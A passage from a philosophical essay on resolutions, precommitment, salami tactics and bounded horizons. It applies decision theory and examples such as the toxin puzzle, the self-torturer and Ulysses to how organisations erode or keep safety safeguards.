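Gauthier concludes that the farmer has the wrong idea of what counts as a reason. The farmer should compare whole courses of action, and only those he can choose. He can't choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because to be sincere he has to intend to keep it. The best course left is to give the assurance and keep it, and this gives him a sufficient reason to help when the time comes. A company that wins a licence by promising to maintain a safeguard is in a similar position once it has the licence.

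Parfit objected that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*. In an earlier example of his, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an armed robber orders a man called Moe to open his safe. Moe takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves. The robber leaves because threats no longer work on Moe. Moe was right to take the drug, but what he says under its influence is still irrational. The farmer might likewise have good reason to become someone who returns help, but no good reason to return it.

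The philosopher David Velleman found Gauthier's account circular. According to Bales and Handfield (2021), in *Resolutions provide reasons*, Gauthier holds that the right rules for choosing are those it would be rational to choose, but we would already need some rules to judge which those are. Bales and Handfield offer a more modest argument. If people who treat their resolutions as reasons do better than people who don't, and luck does not explain the difference, that is some evidence that they are choosing rationally. Anyone who thinks they are irrational needs to explain their success. Parfit could explain it by saying that it shows only that the disposition is worth having.

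### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle makes it harder to agree with Gauthier and McClennen. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time comes to drink it. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink it, and if you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to.

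Gauthier and McClennen say you can form the intention and should then drink the toxin, since you did well to adopt the plan, but many people find this absurd.

Michael Bratman, who wants planners to resist temptation, does not think they should drink the toxin. His test is how you will see the matter at the end of the plan. If the self-torturer revises his plan whenever he prefers to, he will end up somewhere he bitterly regrets. Nobody regrets leaving a toxin undrunk with $1 million in the bank. (In later work Bratman suggests that rationality may put pressure on people to change their current preferences, rather than to act against them.)

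In a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Carl Ginet draws a different distinction. A person who resolves to resist a temptation believes that changing her mind later would be a mistake, while a person who resolves to drink the toxin believes it would be correct.

Ginet's test suits safety decisions better than Bratman's because it can be applied before anyone knows the outcome, while Bratman's relies on regret, which is a poor guide to risk. On the dial that adds a chance of death, a man who stops at 600 has a 60% chance of dying. If he survives, he has $6 million and feels fine, and if he dies, he can't feel regret. Managers who remove a safeguard and have no accident may not regret it either, because after a good result few people ask whether they regret the odds they accepted.

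### Paying for what you already own

Philosophers also argue about resoluteness because it might protect people with cyclic preferences from exploitation. The man who paid for three computer swaps could have saved money by thinking ahead. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) describes a scheme that foresight cannot stop if the exploiter is persistent. But its argument assumed that the victim would still expect to choose rationally at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using decision problems in which each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the sequence.

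Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example with three offers. Suppose a man owns computer A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

```
First offer
 ├─ pay $1 to be left alone            A, minus $1
 └─ refuse → Second offer
              ├─ swap A for B          B
              └─ refuse → Third offer
                           ├─ swap A for C     C
                           └─ refuse           A
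```

He knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards. At the third offer, he would take C. At the second, he is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, he is choosing between B and paying a dollar to keep A, so he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

A resolute man would refuse three times. Gustafsson considers and rejects six accounts of how having a plan could lead such a man to turn down C at the end.

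| What happens when he adopts the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| He follows it against his preference | His preferences already cover everything he cares about, so this is irrational |
| He changes his preferences to fit it | If he has to change them to escape, the original ones were irrational |
| He becomes unable to depart from it | He can obviously still accept C, and a plan that stopped him would be an extra option that the problem does not include |
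| He gains a higher-level preference for being steadfast | Anything he cares about belongs among his ordinary preferences |
| He comes to care about keeping to it | His reasons for adopting it no longer apply by the third offer |
| He follows it unless he prefers not to | He does prefer not to |

Gustafsson asks whether cyclic preferences are rational, so anyone who defends them with a plan that works by changing them concedes his point. The manager is only trying to avoid a disaster, so a plan succeeds for her if adopting it makes her stop wanting to relax the second safeguard.

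Gustafsson's objection to acting against a preference is a bigger problem for her. McClennen could tell her at the second meeting that being resolute has left her better off, because otherwise she would have kept both safeguards on. Gustafsson would reply that she has already relaxed one safeguard, so the alternative to following the plan is now to relax the other as well, which she prefers. I find this hard to answer if she has weighed everything again and still prefers to relax it, so the best defence may be to keep her from doing so.

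### When to reopen the question

The philosopher Richard Holton takes this approach in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*. He defines a resolution as an intention that a person forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. She can *rehearse* the resolution by reminding herself of it and her reasons, *reconsider* it by suspending it while she decides again, or *revise* it. Holton thinks willpower consists mainly in refusing to reconsider, because a person who suspends a resolution under strong temptation will probably revise it.

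It can be rational to avoid reconsidering a question even when you expect that you would answer it differently. Holton (2009) gives an example in lecture notes titled *Strength of Will*. A ship's commander knows that an attacker lies somewhere within a 30-degree arc. He could calculate the exact position and fire one missile, but he expects more attacks and needs his attention for those, so he decides to cover the whole arc with missiles when the time comes. He is right not to reconsider this plan, even though he would do the calculation and change the plan if he did.

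This also helps answer the *bootstrapping* objection that people could give themselves a reason to do anything, however foolish, just by resolving to do it. For Holton, a resolution is mainly a reason not to reopen the question. Once someone has reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many. Bales and Handfield think resolutions do provide reasons for action, but only if forming them was rational and keeping them still is.

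There are several good grounds for reopening a resolution:

- It was trivial and keeping it has become very unpleasant. Holton's example is someone who resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like.
- It no longer serves its purpose. (In the toxin case this rule conflicts with the rule against giving in to a desire one foresaw, and Holton thinks that is why people are unsure what to say about it.)
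- The facts were not as the person believed, or have changed in a way she did not expect.

Gauthier also accepts changes in a person's values and priorities as a reason to reconsider a plan. Allowing this without a further test is risky, because a manager under a deadline will feel that her priorities have changed.

The amount of new information needed to justify abandoning a resolution also varies. Bales and Handfield describe someone who resolves to take one of two equally good jobs to avoid spending the weekend dithering. A small pay rise at the other job is enough to justify switching. A resolution to give up an addictive drug should be much harder to overturn.

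Recent critics doubt that Holton's mechanism works. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can weaken the intention not to reconsider as easily as it weakens the original intention. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) extends the objection to accounts that replace the second intention with a desire, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in vivid.

Holton's best evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who offered children one cookie at once or two if they waited. The children found it harder to wait when they could see the cookies, including the two they would get for waiting. Those who did best covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one took a nap. They succeeded by not thinking about whether to keep waiting, which suggests that it is safer to keep a tempting option from being considered than to rely on rejecting it every time.

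### New evidence and rationalisation

Temptation can change what people believe as well as what they want. Bales and Handfield's example is the Cookie Monster from *Sesame Street*, who has resolved to eat cookies only at weekends. On Monday he sees some and sincerely believes that he will stop after one, and this belief feels to him like something he has learned.

He can still ask how likely he would be to believe it if it were false. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard is unnecessary. A calm reviewer would call it unnecessary 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the reviewer calls it unnecessary, her estimate should rise to 69%. People under a deadline might call it unnecessary 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't. The same verdict from them should raise her estimate only to 27%.

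*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests a related reason for doubt. Someone tempted to break a resolution disagrees with their earlier self, and that disagreement may itself undermine their present judgement. It could also undermine the earlier judgement, but if both were based on the same information and only one was made under pressure, the other deserves more trust.

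It helps to separate new facts from new conclusions. The manager can list what she has learned since making the plan and ask whether she would have accepted it then as a reason to change. If the list is empty, she should suspect rationalisation. Thiokol's reversal before the *Challenger* launch looks bad on this test, since the engineers already knew the forecast when they advised against launching. If the list isn't empty, she should also ask who looked for the new information and why, because even a true finding can mislead her if people searched only for reasons to relax.

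### When the people who made the plan have left

When a company replaces its manager between meetings, separability becomes almost literally true, because the new manager faces only the rest of the decision tree. She did not make the plan and may never have heard of it. The same problem arises if Gauthier's farmer sells his farm before the neighbour's harvest, because the buyer gave no assurance. A neighbour who foresees the sale will not help the farmer in the first place. Organisations therefore gain from making commitments that outlast the people who make them.

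McClennen's account of rules suggests how they could. He borrows John Rawls's distinction between maxims and practices. A *maxim* sums up past experience, and anyone may set it aside when the reasons behind it favour doing something else. Under a *practice*, people give up the right to decide case by case. They may criticise its rules, but changing them usually requires a procedure with its own rules. "We normally keep the scrubber on" is a maxim. "The scrubber stays on unless the safety board changes the rule" belongs to a practice, and a new manager can follow it without having made any resolution herself. NASA's 1985 launch constraint looked like part of a practice, but managers waived it for every later flight, so it restrained them no more than a maxim would have.

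The wording of a resolution can also matter. In *We don't torture*, Holton (2017) notes that Presidents Bush and Obama both said those words, Bush as a statement of fact and Obama as a statement of resolve. Holton observes that people typically frame moral resolutions in terms of intentional acts, such as torture, murder and theft. Similarly, a rule against running the plant with the scrubber off has an advantage over one against running it unsafely, because a manager under pressure can persuade herself that almost anything is safe.

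Holton's critics point out that temptation affects the intention not to reconsider along with everything else in a person's mind. An organisation, unlike a single person, can have someone who doesn't face the deadline decide whether to reopen a plan. That person can ask what has changed since the original decision, and refuse to hold a new review if nothing has.

To do this, she needs a record of the original reasons. If a successor knows only that the scrubber must stay on, she cannot tell whether the rule still serves its purpose. She may drop a rule that matters or keep one that a change in the plant has made pointless. The record should include the danger the rule was meant to prevent, the pressures that the people who wrote it expected, and the findings that would have changed their minds.

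None of this helps if the new leaders understand the plan and reject it. They can rewrite the procedure or appoint a more obliging safety board. McClennen's argument gives them a reason to keep to a practice only if they value what it achieves. A leader who arrives after the company has benefited from the practice may see only its drawbacks.

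## Binding precommitment: changing the later options in advance

A leader who thinks the old safety plan was a mistake won't keep to it out of resolve, but she may keep to it if her predecessors made departing from it impossible or attached serious consequences to doing so. This is *binding precommitment*. The manager who pays someone to hold the key to her second safeguard does worse than a resolute manager, but the arrangement works even if Gustafsson is right that nobody can rationally act against a preference.

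The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two ways of doing this. A worker who keeps failing to save can join a pension scheme that penalises withdrawals, which changes what spending the money costs her. Ulysses used force instead, and took away his power to steer towards the sirens. Smokers who carry no cigarettes raise the price of smoking, since they have to beg for each one, whereas a dieter who gets a surgeon to wire his jaws shut removes the option. (Both examples come from a 1978 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, which Stafforini quotes on a website of excerpts.)

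*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) explains why someone might need to restrict their later options even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a manager counts today's costs and savings in full and all later ones at half. Next month she will be able to skip a safety test, which would save 10 that day and cost 15 one month later. Today the saving counts as 5 and the cost as 7.5, so she wants to run the test. When the day comes, the saving counts as 10 and the cost still as 7.5, so she skips it. Today she would pay up to 2.5 to make skipping impossible.

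Strotz showed that such reversals disappear only if people discount the future at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they approach. Anyone else can either precommit or fall back on sophisticated choice. Strotz himself precommitted by taking his salary in twelve instalments a year rather than nine, although this lost him some interest. He also pointed out that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it for a while, because otherwise they would have had no reason to do it. So a manager's anger at the key-holder on the day of a deadline does not show that the arrangement was a mistake.

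The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, the standard example of precommitment and extended the idea to politics. He later grew sceptical of the extension, because people who write constitutions are mostly binding others. Safety rules that outlast their makers likewise bind successors who never agreed to them and may have good reasons for wanting to remove them.

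### The flood plain

Precommitment can also help someone whose preferences never change. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But if people do build there, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees.

Suppose living on the plain is worth 4 more to the owners than living elsewhere, floods would cost them 10, and levees that prevent the damage would cost taxpayers 6.

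```
Owners
 ├─ build elsewhere            owners 0,   taxpayers 0    (total 0)
 └─ build on the plain → Government
      ├─ no levees             owners −6,  taxpayers 0    (total −6)
      └─ levees                owners +4,  taxpayers −6   (total −2)
```

Once the houses are there, a government that cares about the total builds the levees, because −2 is better than −6. The owners foresee this, so they build the houses. Announcing beforehand that there will be no levees doesn't help, because everyone knows the government will want to build them once the houses are there. If it could bind itself not to build levees, the owners would expect to lose 6 and would stay away. A law against building on the plain would also work.

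Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers are not stupid, evil or short-sighted. They take the whole future into account at each decision. But at the second decision they can't influence the first, because the owners have already acted on what they expected.

A review board that grants waivers can get into the same position. If engineers know that the board would rather waive a test than delay a finished product, they have little reason to leave time for the test. When the board comes to decide, the product is finished and the test has been missed, so the waiver may well be the better choice.

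### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose someone gains g by breaking a commitment, other people detect the breach with probability q, and a detected breach costs the offender P. If the offender cares about expected gains, the commitment holds only when

qP > g

With a gain of 10 and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 20. If inspectors raise that chance to 80%, a penalty of 13 is enough.

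P can be a loss of credibility instead of a fine. Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment* that a country that abandons one commitment discredits others it would still like people to believe. He adds that a commitment anyone could cancel by declaration would be worthless from the start. Whatever form P takes, it deters only if the offender expects it, so a severe penalty that nobody would impose counts as zero.

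The penalty has to exceed the gain at every step, because each step is a new decision. A penalty of 25 deters a company from relaxing a safeguard in an ordinary month, when doing so gains it 10, but not just before a launch, when the same change gains it 30.

### Why small breaches get through

Penalties usually depend on the size of the breach, and people tend to excuse small lapses and punish large ones harshly. Suppose a company gains 10 by removing a whole safeguard and a proportionate share of that by removing part of it. The penalty is 40 times the square of the fraction removed, and the chance of detection is one half.

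| Share removed in one step | Gain | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 40 | 20 | no |
| Half | 5 | 10 | 5 | breaks even |
| A tenth | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes |

A company that would never remove the safeguard all at once can remove it a tenth at a time. In total, it gains 10 and expects to pay 2 in penalties. If the penalty instead depended on the total removed since the start, the company would do best to stop after removing about a quarter of the safeguard. Measuring from the original baseline therefore limits this drift but doesn't prevent the first few steps.

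A penalty proportional to the breach would solve the problem in theory, since the expected penalty would be twice the gain at every size, but somebody has to impose it. The political leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had cut away his rivals in Hungary like slices of salami, and *salami tactics* now means taking a series of gains that are each too small to provoke a response. *Salami Tactics* (2021) models this for rival states. One state changes the situation without asking, for example by moving a border fence, and its rival then decides whether to retaliate. The rival should accept the change if it would lose more by retaliating than it expects to save in present and future influence.

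Suppose a rival loses 1 with each slice and would lose 3 by retaliating. If it considers the slices one at a time, it never retaliates, and after ten slices it has lost 10. Retaliating at the first slice would have been worthwhile if it had prevented the other nine. The aggressor therefore gains by making each slice look like the final one. *Salami Tactics* lists five conditions that favour the method: the rival does not fear the future, it would lose a lot by retaliating, the change is hard to reverse, the aggressor loses little by making it, and the aggressor expects further gains. The method seems to work. *Salami Tactics* cites Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by threats.

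No one has to plan the series of small compromises. *Salami Tactics* allows for leaders who take opportunities as they arise, and a plant whose managers cut costs whenever they can will meet most of the five conditions too. Once the managers have sold a cooling unit, an inspector who objects has to demand a replacement.

Schelling illustrates the tactic with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, wades about at the same depth, and goes a little deeper. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling says most commitments have a threshold below which they don't operate, because nobody starts a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border. An intruder can test that threshold and claim it was an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, the intrusion becomes a precedent. Small breaches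 are therefore harder to recognise as breaches, which lowers q as well as P.

He suggests that a defender who can't respond to every small breach might respond to a few of them unreasonably. If one breach in twenty drew the full penalty of 40, the expected penalty for removing a tenth of the safeguard would be 2, twice the gain. This may work between hostile states. Inside a company it would mean punishing a few people severely for what their colleagues do every week, and staff would probably start hiding small problems.

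### Sharp lines

A better remedy is to set a line and penalize the first small step over it as heavily as a large one. If any reduction in the safeguard carries a penalty of 40, removing a tenth has an expected penalty of 20 and a gain of 1. A sharp line also makes breaches easier to see. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules partly because everyone can tell when a policymaker departs from them.

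Zero is an especially good place to set a limit. Postrel reports in *A Nobel Winner Can Help You Keep Your Resolutions* that Schelling thought a complete ban on cigarettes was easier to enforce than a flexible ration. He had tried smoking only after the evening meal, but the rule led him into tortured reasoning about whether, for example, a sandwich at four o'clock counted as an evening meal. In a 1984 article that Stafforini also quotes, Schelling advises people to limit the kind of thing they do rather than the amount, and to allow no exceptions.

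With personal rules of this sort, no outsider imposes P. The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed that people resist temptation because they treat each choice as a precedent. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) turned this into a model in which people don't know how strong their willpower is and can't fully remember why they acted as they did, so they judge themselves by their record. Suppose a drink is worth 1 to a recovering alcoholic and staying sober is worth 100. If having the drink would lower his confidence, and with it his chance of staying sober, from 80% to 50%, his expected loss is 30. The penalty for this small lapse is large because the lapse makes him less likely to keep something he values so highly.

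When the threat of a full relapse is what keeps someone to a rule, a single lapse becomes dangerous. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) models someone who overvalues the present and whose past use of a drug increases her craving for it. If her past use is heavy, she ends up consuming too much whatever she does. If it is light, she can avoid this only by adopting a line beyond which she expects to give up all restraint. That expectation keeps her below the line each day. An unexpected shock can push her over a line that permits moderate use, but Dong finds that a line at complete abstinence doesn't have this weakness.

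Organisations face a version of this problem if P is a loss that they can suffer only once, such as a reputation for never having waived a rule. After the first waiver, that loss no longer deters further ones. Organisations can reduce the risk by keeping normal operations well within the rule's limits, so that an accident or a bad week doesn't cause a breach, and by penalising each further breach separately.

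Any line is also likely to be somewhat arbitrary. If a plant may add 2 percentage points of risk, a manager can fairly ask what is so terrible about 2.1, and perhaps nothing is. The self-torturer had the same trouble justifying stopping at setting 299 rather than 300. Precommitment gives him a reason to stop that resolve did not, because the next setting now brings a penalty as well as a little pain. An arbitrary line can still be worth having, provided that people expect others to enforce it.

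Some limits are easier to defend than others because people notice when they are crossed. Schelling remarks that if the United States let an invader take California, nobody would believe a promise to stop the invasion at the Mississippi, though the river would be slightly more believable than other lines nearby. People would also notice a rule against any O-ring erosion becoming a rule against too much erosion. After NASA made that change, it was arguing about thousandths of an inch of erosion.

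Sharp lines also forbid some harmless things and allow some dangerous ones just inside the limit. Bénabou and Tirole show that people can become so afraid of appearing weak to themselves that they follow a rule even when it makes them worse off, as misers and workaholics do.

### When the facts change

The most obvious drawback of binding is that the rule may have been a mistake from the start, or may have suited conditions that no longer exist. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* uses the example of a river that seldom floods but one day sweeps away people's homes. Under a strict rule against bailouts, the government can't help them, though they did nothing reckless.

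Suppose that without a commitment there is a 30% chance that a company will wrongly drop a safeguard, causing a loss of 80. A binding rule prevents this expected loss of 24. If there is a 10% chance that the safeguard will become harmful and that keeping it will cause a loss of 100, the rule also adds an expected loss of 10, so it is worth having. If the chance of the safeguard becoming harmful is 30%, the rule adds an expected loss of 30, and the company should stay free to choose. Strotz thought this kind of uncertainty, about both future tastes and future opportunities, was the main reason people don't precommit more often.

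Delaying rule changes keeps some of the flexibility. Kydland and Prescott suggest that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only two years after Congress passes them. If a waiver takes a month to come into force, the manager who wants to skip a safety test counts the saving as 5 and the cost as 7.5 when she decides whether to apply, so she doesn't apply. She can still change a rule that has become pointless, as long as the change can wait. Schelling's advice to individuals includes a similar device, requiring notice before a relapse and letting the person withdraw that notice.

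External controls may also leave people less able to restrain themselves. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, someone who starts out under such controls is less likely to trust himself later, because he hasn't had the chance to learn what he can resist. Similarly, a company whose staff have only ever worked under locks and sign-offs may do badly when someone removes those controls.

### Escape clauses and renegotiation

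Some emergencies can't wait out a delay, so most rules contain an *escape clause*, which lets a party relax its commitment under stated conditions. It is hard to tell whether those conditions hold. If one decision in twenty involves a real emergency, and another four involve deadlines that people describe as emergencies, only a fifth of the claims are genuine. A reviewer who can't tell them apart has to approve the false claims or reject the true one. If she approves them all, five decisions in twenty bypass the rule, and staff learn that claiming an emergency is the normal way to get things done.

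Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar result for personal rules. If a person can later tell a real excuse from an invented one, and is fairly confident of his willpower, he can follow a flexible rule such as jogging every day except in extreme weather. If he can't tell them apart, he can't keep to the flexible rule. Depending on how strong his will is, he either skips the jog on easy days too or makes himself jog in a blizzard to prove that he isn't making excuses.

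A penalty for invoking an emergency clause can replace some of the checking. Suppose relaxing a safeguard is worth 100 in a real emergency and 10 under a deadline. If the penalty is 20, people will invoke the clause only in emergencies, even if no reviewer can verify anything. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made this argument in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) for trade treaties that let a country temporarily depart from its obligations if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. The method fails when the people invoking the clause care more about the deadline than the emergency, which can easily happen if the emergency mainly threatens others.

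Even a commitment without an escape clause can fail through renegotiation. Suppose a company would gain 10 by dropping a safeguard but would then owe a business partner 40. The company offers the partner 5 to release it from the penalty. The partner gets nothing if the company keeps the safeguard, so he accepts, and the penalty doesn't deter the company. Ulysses guarded against renegotiation by telling his crew to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. He had also stopped their ears with wax, which kept him from bargaining with them.

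The power of release is safer with someone who would lose more from the breach than the company would gain. If the neighbours would lose 50 from dropping the safeguard and the company would gain less than that, the company won't offer enough to persuade them. The weakest arrangement is a rule that the bound party can rewrite alone, since P is then only the embarrassment of rewriting it. A company can rewrite its own policy this way, but not a statute. Spinoza observed that even kings have understood this, and tell their judges to ignore any unlawful order the king later gives.

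### Not finding the trigger

Many commitments, such as those tied to capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, apply only once a condition is met. A party can avoid doing what it promised, without breaking its word, by failing to discover that the condition has been met.

Suppose a company has promised to add safeguards costing 50 if its tests show a product to be dangerous, and there is an even chance that it is. A thorough test would detect the danger 90% of the time and a weak test 40% of the time. The company therefore expects to spend 22.5 on safeguards if it tests thoroughly and 10 if it tests weakly, so the weak test saves it 12.5 without breaking its promise. Raising P makes no difference, because there is no breach to punish. This doesn't require dishonesty, since a team choosing between two reasonable tests may find more reasons to favor the quicker one.

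Bénabou and Tirole raise the same question about people who keep diaries of their own lapses. A diary helps only if the writer is honest in it, and someone who has just given in would rather leave the page blank. One solution is to treat a blank page as a lapse. For a company, this means the safeguards apply unless a good test shows they are unnecessary, so skipping the test gains nothing. The company will then want a test that finds no danger, so someone else should choose it.

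### Whether people will bind themselves

Experimenters have offered commitment contracts to ordinary people and compared them with others who got no offer. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they chose. Bénabou and Tirole cite an early version of the study as evidence that people want such accounts. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance went to charity if they failed a urine test after six months. *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), by Scott Halpern and colleagues, compares American smokers who had to deposit their own money with smokers who could only win a reward.

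| Trial | Share who accepted | Result among everyone offered the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ashraf, Karlan and Yin: locked savings | 28% | Average balances grew by 81 percentage points more than in the control group over a year |
| Giné, Karlan and Zinman: smoking deposit | 11% | 3 points more likely to pass the test at six months |
| Halpern and colleagues: smoking deposit | 14% | 10.2% stopped smoking for six months, against 6.0% with usual care |
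| Halpern and colleagues: reward only | 90% | 15.7% stopped smoking for six months |

The contracts seem to work well for the people who sign them. If the offer in the second trial had no effect on smokers who turned it down, it raised the pass rate by about 27 percentage points among those who accepted. Halpern and colleagues estimated that deposits beat rewards by 13 points among people willing to accept either scheme, but rewards did better overall because so few people would risk their own money.

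All three trials used outcomes that a bank clerk or a laboratory could check, and the smokers couldn't choose an easier test or vote to change the rules. Organisations that write their own safety commitments can often do both. They may also be reluctant, as the smokers were, to sign anything with serious consequences for them, and those most likely to drift have the most to lose by signing.

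## Bounded horizons: deciding on a fixed stretch of steps at once

A commitment can hold people to a limit only after someone has chosen it. Choosing a limit is hard to do one step at a time, because the next step nearly always looks small. With a *bounded horizon*, people decide on a fixed, finite stretch of steps at once and limit the total. The limit can be a number of steps, such as 50 settings on the self-torturer's dial, or an amount of risk, such as 2 percentage points at a chemical plant.

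The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) applies this thought to climate policy. A small rise in British aviation taxes might close a regional airport and put people out of work, while making a negligible difference to the climate. A government that considers each such policy separately could reject them all, just as the self-torturer could accept every turn of the dial. It could instead first decide on the total cut in emissions, then look for the least painful policies that achieve it.

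### Broad brackets and short horizons

Economists call something close to this choice bracketing. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) says that people bracket *broadly* when they assess the consequences of all their choices together, and *narrowly* when they make each choice in isolation. Broad bracketing generally leads to better results, but people often fail to do it even when they could. The experiments in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* split a decision into several smaller ones, each with its own budget. Someone who brackets broadly will end up with the total she likes best among those the budgets allow. Depending on the experiment, 85% to 100% of subjects did not choose that way.

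Philosophers tend to discuss plans instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes a related idea from Robert Nozick. After ten advances, the self-torturer starts to treat the next one as a symbol of all the advances he might make later, and the thought of where those lead deters him. He is then judging the whole stretch, although he is choosing only whether to take one step.

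Broad bracketing can make people more or less cautious. Many people would refuse to toss a coin once to win $200 or lose $100, but a hundred tosses are much more attractive, because the wins make up for the losses and the chance of losing money overall is less than 1 in 2,000. Safe years can't make up for an explosion at a plant, so fifty small chances of an explosion look worse together than separately.

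Read and colleagues also think that narrower brackets are sometimes better. One reason might be that a package can hide a bad step. If 49 changes each benefit a plant by 1 and another harms it by 20, the net benefit is 29, and a manager who can only accept or reject the whole package will approve the bad change too. So it makes sense to limit the total and still check each step.

A bounded horizon helps the self-torturer because it is fixed, not because it is short. Suppose, as a simplification, that he prefers the higher of two settings up to 50 apart, and the lower of two that are further apart. With a bounded horizon, he decides once about the stretch from 0 to 50, treats 50 as the end, and stops there with $500,000. Carlson's rule also picks 50, because it is the highest setting that he prefers to every lower one. If he instead looks 50 settings ahead every week from wherever he is, he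 always prefers to continue, and he ends up at 1000. Looking further ahead doesn't stop him. At 50 he knows that 1000 would be terrible, but he still prefers stopping at 51 to stopping at 50, so he takes another step.

### Reasoning back from the end of the dial

A sophisticated chooser who reasons back from the end of the dial finds a stopping point that depends, as before, on the dial's length. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, give the rule formally. Let N be the last setting, and let s(n) be the setting where he will finally stop if he has reached n. Then:

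s(N) = N

s(n) = n if he prefers stopping at n to stopping at s(n+1); otherwise s(n) = s(n+1)

On Quinn's dial, N is 1000. He would stop at 949, because the end is 51 settings away, and at every 51st setting below that, down to 31. He therefore starts at 0 and stops at 31 with $310,000. If the dial runs to 1020 instead, 0 is one of the stopping points, so he never starts.

Jin and Yang show that this is a general feature of the method, since moving the end later does not always make the person stop later. They propose a different solution that behaves better in this respect. It picks the latest stopping point that a person can reach without passing a moment when stopping at once is better than every later stop up to that point. But the self-torturer never passes such a moment, because the next setting always looks better than the present one, so their rule would send him to 1000.

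The calculation that stops him at 31 also depends on halting being final. In Quinn's story he can resume, because the offer returns every week. Suppose there are as many weekly offers as settings. In the last week he will advance from wherever he is. The week before, he can foresee this, so he is choosing between ending one setting higher and two settings higher, and he prefers two. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so he always advances.

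| Last setting on the dial | Where he stops if one refusal ends the offers | Where he stops if the offer returns every week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51 | 0 | 51 |
| 1000 | 31 | 1000 |
| 1020 | 0 | 1020 |

The persistent exploiter in *Money Pump with Foresight* relies on the same difference. If a refusal ended the trading, a victim with foresight would never end up with something he likes less than what he had at the start. When offers come every week, even a self-torturer who foresees going to 1000 gains little by staying at 0 this week, because he can also foresee accepting next week.

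Organisations that refuse an offer usually face it again. A manager who refuses to cut a safety test this month will hear the same proposal at the next deadline.

The first row of the table is the best argument for a bounded horizon. If the dial ends at 50, a chooser who looks ahead stops at 50 whether or not refusals are final, and so does a myopic one. But both go all the way to the end. Whoever sets a limit should therefore expect people to use all of it, and should choose a total that would be acceptable in full. If the dial really runs to 1000, the chooser who looks ahead will still prefer 51 when he gets to 50, so he needs resolve or a binding commitment to treat 50 as the end.

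A short stretch, such as a dial that ends at 50, also spares the self-torturer from having to predict what he would do after a long series of lapses. On the longer dial, to work out that he should stop at 31, he has to predict what he would do at 949, a setting he could reach only by passing eighteen earlier points where he should have stopped. It would be odd for him to be sure that he would stop at the nineteenth. *Money Pump with Foresight* suggests that he could dismiss past lapses as isolated mistakes if the sequence is not too long, but eighteen lapses are a lot to dismiss that way.

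### When nobody knows where the dial ends

People who relax safeguards seldom know which relaxation will be the last. Without knowing that, they can't begin to reason backward, because they need a value for s(N). According to Jin and Yang, there is no widely accepted solution for infinite sequences.

One problem is that there are too many solutions. Suppose the dial has no end, refusals are final, and the self-torturer expects to stop at 50 or, if he passes that, at 101, then 152, and so on. At 50 he believes that taking one more step would lead him on to 101, which is too far, so he stops. But he could equally well expect to stop at 3, 54, 105 and so on, and then he would stop at 3. There are 51 such patterns, one for each first stop from 0 to 50, and his preferences between neighbouring settings don't determine which to expect.

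An endless sequence isn't always worse than one with a known end. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (2019) gives an example where, if the end is known, the only stable pattern is to stop at once, however distant the end is. Without an end, a second pattern is also stable, and the chooser does better under it at every point. On the endless dial, the self-torturer would like to follow the pattern that stops at 50. An announced limit of 50 might give him the expectation he needs, though it would stop working if he once went to 51 and stopped there without harm.

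In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, the philosopher Budolfson (2024) doubts that anyone could choose a sensible limit at the start. The self-torturer can't learn from a few minutes at a setting what it is like to live with that pain, or how much the money will mean to him by then. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping.

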